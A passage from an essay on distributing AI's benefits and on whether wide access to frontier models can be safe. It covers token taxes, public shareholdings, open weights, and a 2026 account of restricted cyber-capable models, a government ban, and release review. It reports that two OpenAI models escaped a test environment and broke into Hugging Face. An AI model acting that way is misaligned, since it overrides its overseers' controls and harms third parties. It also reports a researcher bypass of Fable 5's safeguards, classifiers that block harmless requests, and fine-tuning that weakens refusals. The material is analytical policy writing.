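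**Taxes on AI use.** AI companies can easily avoid a tax on profits, the most obvious kind, by moving their profits to countries with lower taxes. Suppose a company makes $100 million in profit from customers in Ghana, but its Ghanaian branch pays $95 million of that to a sister company in a tax haven for the right to use the model. Ghana can then tax only $5 million, so a 25% tax raises $1.25 million instead of $25 million.

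Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax", which the user's country would collect on each sale. At a 10% rate, an AI company that bills a user $1 would owe that country's government 10 cents, wherever the company's headquarters and servers are. They would exempt smaller AI companies and, to avoid discouraging investment, sales to other businesses.

The company that runs the servers would check the number of tokens against its own records. If it couldn't verify the number, the government would charge a standard amount based on average use of that kind of model. As a last resort, auditors would look inside the system. Irwin and colleagues accept that nobody yet has a reliable way to do the first two steps. An AI company could hide some of the tokens its model uses for reasoning, or secretly switch to a cheaper model. Customers could avoid the tax altogether by running an open-weight model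 on their own machines.

The amount a poor country could raise is also small for now. If foreign companies earn about ₹100 a year from each Indian user, a 10% tax brings in ₹10 per user, or roughly 11 cents. Free services would raise nothing, because there is no bill to tax. The tax would also miss much of the automation that is supposed to justify it. If a bank replaces its call centre with AI, its purchase is a sale between businesses, which the tax would not cover. The government could still tax what the bank sells to its customers, but it could do that without a token tax.

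A token tax can also reduce access. The company may pass the tax on to users, and those who can barely afford the service would give it up first. Speakers of languages that take more tokens would pay more tax for the same sentence unless the rates differed by language, as Irwin and colleagues suggest. A tax on computing instead of tokens might be easier to check, but countries with data centres would probably collect most of it.

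The United States may also object. It threatened tariffs when European countries taxed American companies' digital services. Irwin and colleagues think that groups of countries could resist such pressure better than a single country could. This is plausible for the European Union, but less so for a group of poor countries that rely on American aid or trade.

**Public and global shareholdings.** A government can also share in the profits by owning part of AI companies. It could buy shares, or ask for them in return for land, electricity or a tax holiday. Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, calculates how productive AI would have to be for the United States to fund payments to its people worth 11% of national income. The required productivity depends strongly on the share of AI's capital income that the public receives through taxes or ownership. If the public gets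 about 15%, AI must make automated tasks 5 to 7 times as productive as they are with today's automation, compared with 3.2 times if it gets 33%.

In this model, the required productivity rises with the size of the payment and falls with the public's share, each raised to the power of 0.66. A payment of 5% of national income would need only 3.3 times today's productivity at the lower share. Full public ownership would reduce the required multiple from 3.2 to about 1.5 if costs stayed the same. The first 18 percentage points of extra public income therefore lower the required productivity more than the next 67. Nayebi presents the model as a test of institutions rather than a forecast, and it assumes that AI creates no new kinds of work.

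These results don't carry over to countries without AI companies, where a third of the local AI profits may be close to nothing. Such a country could buy shares abroad, as the state funds of Singapore and Abu Dhabi do. But the country in the call-centre example was $750 million a year worse off, and at a return of 5%, it would need $15 billion of shares, or $300 per citizen, to make up the loss. Even a smaller holding would be useful insurance, because AI shares would probably do well if the call centres closed. But if investors have overestimated how much of the gain companies will keep, as they did in the 1990s, the country could lose its savings as well.

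A global fund would avoid this problem if AI companies or rich governments gave it the shares. Dennis and colleagues include equity in AI companies among the ways to share the proceeds internationally. The fund's rules would need to protect it against companies issuing cheap new shares to insiders or moving their best products elsewhere. They would also need to address a conflict of interest, since governments that depend on an AI company's dividends have a reason to regulate it leniently.

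### Would companies still invest?

People may invest less in inventions if they have to share the profits. Irwin and colleagues accept that this is a serious objection and cite research finding that taxes affect where inventors live and that higher rates reduce the number of patents. Slower invention would also hurt poor people if it delayed, for example, a cheap vaccine or a better crop.

Whether a levy discourages investment depends largely on when the company has to pay. Suppose a project costs $10 billion and has a 10% chance of earning $200 billion, so it earns $20 billion on average. The Windfall Clause would reduce this average by only $80 million, and the company would still go ahead. A 60% levy on the same profits would reduce it to $8 billion, and the company would drop the project. The clause could still stop some projects that have a very small chance of earning enormous profits.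 A project that costs $19 billion and has a 1% chance of earning $2 trillion also earns $20 billion on average, but the clause would reduce this to about $18.3 billion, which is less than the project costs.

Korinek and Lockwood think taxes on consumption should do less harm because they don't reduce the reward for saving and investing. A company also can't escape a tax on its sales in Kenya by moving its headquarters to Dubai. Nordhaus found that American companies kept inventing while capturing about 2% of the value of their inventions, so they evidently don't need most of that value to keep inventing, though they might have invented less for 1%.

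Publishing a model's weights can reduce its developer's profit more than any of these taxes. In the shopkeeper's case, the developer gained $15 a month by charging $20. Competition among hosts could lower the price to $6, which would save the shopkeeper $14 a month. The developer would make $1 at most, and nothing if the shopkeeper chose another host. Chip owners may then receive part of the income, especially when chips are scarce.

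Free release therefore leaves less profit for a trust or a public fund to share. Nayebi finds that competition in general also shrinks the pool of profits, while lowering prices. A country with many AI users but no AI shares should usually prefer the lower prices. The choice is harder if its people may lose their wages, because they would still need income for everything besides AI.

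## Can access be wide without being dangerous?

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up profit and any control over who uses the model and for what. Losing that control matters because some of the abilities that make a model useful can also be used to do serious harm. For example, both a bank and a thief can use a capable model to look for security flaws in the bank's payment software.

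Medicine has a similar problem. Some gene therapies enter a patient's cells inside the shell of a simple virus. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its newest models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of such a shell better than specialised models could, although it had not explicitly trained them for this. Researchers call such abilities dual-use because a doctor could use them to improve a treatment and somebody else could use them to work on a dangerous virus.

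Developers can't easily separate a model's dangerous abilities from its useful ones. Anthropic attributes the hacking skill of its Claude Mythos models to their general strength in programming and reasoning, which customers want for ordinary work. But an AI reading tutor or crop adviser doesn't need that level of skill, so the conflict between wide access and safety mainly concerns the most capable models and a few subjects.

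### What can be undone

The ways of sharing AI differ in what the provider can still do if something goes wrong.

| What people get | What the provider can do later | What users then lose |
|---|---|---|
| A subscription or free app | Close accounts, block topics or change the model | The service, at once |
| An API | The same, and look for suspicious patterns in the requests | Every product they built on it |
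| Downloaded weights | Publish a safer version and hope that people switch | Nothing they already have |
| A published method | Nothing | Nothing |

Khawam, a lawyer, makes the same point about weights in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), but argues that controls can still work at some chokepoints. For example, a government could restrict advanced chips or the companies that host a model for others, but it could not find every private copy.

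A company doesn't have complete control over a closed model either. It can't take back an answer the model has already given. Thieves may steal the model's weights, and rivals may train their own model on its answers, a technique called distillation.

Suppose a model brings $10 million of benefit a month, and there is some chance that criminals will use it to do $200 million of damage a month. If the company hosts the model, it notices after a month and shuts it down. If it has published the weights, the damage continues for a year, until defences catch up. The expected results over that year are:

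| Chance of serious misuse | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $89 million gain | $120 million loss |
| 2% | $114 million gain | $72 million gain |

At the lower risk, publishing would still be the better choice if it produced roughly a third more benefit than hosting, perhaps by reaching people whose languages the company ignores. The example assumes that the company notices the misuse, which it may not, and that criminals don't already have a similar model. If they do, publishing another adds little harm.

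The power to stop misuse is also the power to cut off a hospital. Both sides of that power became visible in 2026.

### Who got the strongest models

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the plan to let defenders repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Access went to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

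All eleven named partners are based in the United States, and organisations elsewhere soon asked to join. By April 17, three Indian payment companies, One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs, had pressed Anthropic to let them test Mythos on their own systems, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). In late April, several American banks already had access, but European banks were still waiting (Cyprus Mail, 2026). Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, said that all institutions should be able to use the model, to keep competition fair and reduce the risk of misuse (Retail Banker International).

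The European Union still had no access in mid-May. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, warned that this could leave Europe exposed to AI-powered attacks. Payment Expert (2026) reported that OpenAI took the opportunity to write to the European Commission. Competition between the two companies therefore gave Europe some hope of another supplier.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It estimated that, for most of them, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing such organisations is a sensible way to protect as many people as possible with few licences, but it favours large suppliers over, say, the hospital system of a country with 5 million people. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers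 and software maintainers will need such tools. About 200 organisations had them at the time, which is one in a thousand even if only 200,000 need them.

A week later Anthropic began selling a model of the same class in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for its existing partners. Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request. If a request seems to concern hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older and weaker model answers instead.

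This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but it affected some users much more than others. At launch, Anthropic's classifiers diverted most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. A university laboratory studying malaria might have paid for the new model but had most of its requests answered by the old one.

### The nineteen-day ban

On June 12, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. The order came at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone that evening.

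The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. If that is right, the ban deprived users of Fable 5 while attackers could still find the flaws with other models.

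Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outside experts agreed. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. Anthropic showed the research to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who concluded that "the Fable 5 export controls harm US cybersecurity", according to the think tank CEPA.

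The government didn't publicly disclose a specific threat. An anonymous official called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted to stop the release for Americans too, and used export controls because they were available. Another official had said the model should stay locked down until the government's own security systems were stronger. That could be a good reason for a short delay, but nobody outside the government can check whether it was the real reason.

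Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, while Anthropic's foreign partners had to wait. The public regained access to Fable 5 on July 1, with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks programmers' harmless requests more often, so the settlement also inconvenienced ordinary users.

*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collects strong reactions from European politicians. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and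 Britain. Countries with less money and fewer engineers than Britain or France would find it harder to replace a model overnight, and they have less influence in Washington.

### Government review before release

Ten days before the ban, President Trump had signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme in which the government would test powerful models before their release. The order included an explicit statement that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on June 26, OpenAI limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI did not get the go-ahead for a broad launch until July.

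Adam Conner argues that these steps amount to licensing, because companies have seen what may happen if they refuse (*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Center for American Progress). A White House official denied this and told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The sequence of events supports Conner, although OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to cooperate.

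The White House has not published the scheme's rules. As Conner (2026) points out in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, it is therefore unclear which models the rules cover and whether they prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments. So a central bank in another country can't tell whether it is eligible for early access, or whom to ask.

Review before release is reasonable in itself. Belfield proposed in 2024 that regulators authorise risky models based on independent tests. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent legal process that rests on technical facts. Conner would add review by the courts. Published criteria would help foreign users in particular, because they can't vote for the government that makes the decision.

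The scheme also has a large gap because it covers only closed models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Open models go unreviewed even though, unlike closed ones, they can't be withdrawn after release. One explanation is that a voluntary scheme relies on companies wanting the government's goodwill, and many leading open models come from China. "China doesn't care about that," a source says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Officials may include open models later, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026).

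### The argument over open weights

People worry about publishing the weights of very capable models because this would in effect mean publishing the models without their safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same underlying model. In Anthropic's tests, which did not include attempts to get around the safeguards, classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks. But classifiers are separate software, and someone running downloaded weights could leave them out. Fine-tuning, which taught Sunflower Ugandan languages for a few hundred dollars, can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

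Crime figures show less clearly how much harm open models add. allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026) reports that INTERPOL found AI played a part in 55% of reported cybercrimes in Africa, and that reported losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million. But the 55% could include scammers who used a free chatbot to correct their spelling, and it doesn't show how many of the crimes would have failed without AI or how many needed an open model. Reported losses can also rise because more victims report them.

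The evidence on biology is even less direct. Anthropic's test with virus shells measured what a model could predict, but an attacker would also need materials, a laboratory and practical skill. Anthropic still widened its restrictions, though it called this a precaution and admitted that they were too broad. A biological attack may be unlikely, but it could do so much damage that even a small increase in its probability matters.

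Supporters of open weights can point to the ban itself. While Fable 5 was switched off, outside researchers couldn't test it to see whether Amazon's method was dangerous. They could still run open models, repeat each other's experiments on the same version, and publish what they found. The Indian payment companies could also search their own code with an open model, without asking anyone's permission or sending the code abroad. The open model would probably miss flaws that Mythos could find, but using it would be better than waiting.

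Open weights also limit how much power a few companies and governments have over everyone else. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes decisions about who may use frontier models as moving quietly from open politics into national security. A country with a good open model has some protection against these decisions, but the protection is limited because most of the computing power needed to run such models is in the United States and China.

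Keeping a model closed doesn't make it safe either. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that two of its models, whose weights were unpublished, had got out of a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, though no criminal was using them. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions in five days.

Much of the disagreement is about timing, because open models are some months behind closed ones. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. The delay is valuable for software because defenders who get the closed model first can fix many flaws before everyone has a similar tool.

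A few months to prepare helps much less against a biological threat than against software flaws. Scientists needed most of a year to develop the first Covid-19 vaccines, and manufacturers then needed much longer to supply the world. The case for holding back model weights is therefore stronger for advanced biological abilities than for the ability to find software flaws, even if the chance of misuse is smaller.

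The delay also weakens some arguments for openness. Researchers who study open models learn about dangers that the newest closed models may no longer pose. A bank that defends itself with an open model is fairly evenly matched against a criminal using the same model, but not against a government with a better one. And open models will do little to spread power if the leading developers can turn a lead of a few months into a lasting one.

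### Middle courses

There are options between publishing a model and withholding it entirely, but they all have drawbacks, which often fall on the people who already have the least access.

Developers can release models in stages. Anthropic waited nine weeks between announcing Mythos Preview and releasing Fable 5. Most people lost little, since users who can't afford the newest models already wait a year or more for prices to fall. Developers of open models could offer an API for a few months and publish the weights only if no serious misuse appears. The wait would be hardest on groups such as Sunbird AI that need to alter a model or run it offline, and if serious misuse did appear, they might never get the weights.

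**Early access for defenders.** When a company repairs widely used software, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people in Malawi who have never heard of Mythos. But an update can also show attackers where the flaw was, which puts organisations that are slow to install it in more danger. Among emerging and developing economies facing the highest risks to their financial sectors, 77% have weak cybersecurity, compared with 12% of high-income countries, according to The New Statesman's *World Bank reports high cyber risks in emerging economies* (2026), an article in a Ghanaian newspaper. (The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat if riskier economies also tend to have weaker defences.)

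Glasswing's repairs also do not cover software that only one country uses, such as a national payment system. Anthropic thinks the bottleneck is now checking and repairing flaws rather than finding them. Poorer countries may therefore gain more from money for technicians who install updates than from a few extra licences for Mythos.

**Checks on users.** Since October 2026, security teams have been able to apply to Anthropic for one of three levels of access. Anthropic offers its strongest model for hacking and biology, described in *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only to security teams and life scientists it has vetted.

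Such checks turn away many honest people for each dangerous one they stop. Suppose 100,000 people apply and ten of them are criminals. A check that catches nine of them but rejects 5% of honest applicants will turn away about 5,000 honest people. More of these will probably be in poor countries, where a two-person security firm may have no certificates or well-known customers to vouch for it. Human review of rejected applications would help, but the company has little commercial reason to pay for it.

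Monitoring also reduces privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps requests to its Mythos models for 30 days to investigate misuse. A hospital in a country that forbids storing patients' records abroad may be unable to accept this. Anthropic plans to offer monitoring that leaves the data on the customer's own systems, but a small clinic may not have a suitable system.

A company or an international body could run a strong model for clinics and ministries in poorer countries at a low price, with the model's safeguards in place. At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million tokens of output, a thousand answers of 400 tokens would cost $20, plus a smaller charge for reading the questions. The recipients would get a better model than they could run themselves, but they couldn't adapt it freely, and the host or its government could cut them off. Where access is a reward for joining a safety agreement,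 they could also lose it in a dispute over the agreement.

Preparation can reduce this danger. The June order left Anthropic's older models running, so a hospital that had already tested one could have switched to it the same evening. Contracts could require the host to keep an older model available and give notice before withdrawing the new one. A government's emergency order could still override such a contract, which is a reason to also keep an open model ready.

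**Sharing applications.** Dennis and colleagues would start by sharing useful applications, which carry little risk because each can do so little. A tool that only reads photographs of eyes, for example, can't help anyone break into a bank. Sharing such tools avoids most of the conflict between access and safety, and many of the health and education tools backed by good evidence are similarly narrow.

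However, somebody has to decide in advance what each application is for. Donors would probably pay for common needs that are easy to measure, and local developers would have nothing they could turn into a product of their own. A nurse in Kano may know of a use that no donor has thought of, but she can't try it with a tool that only reads photographs of eyes.
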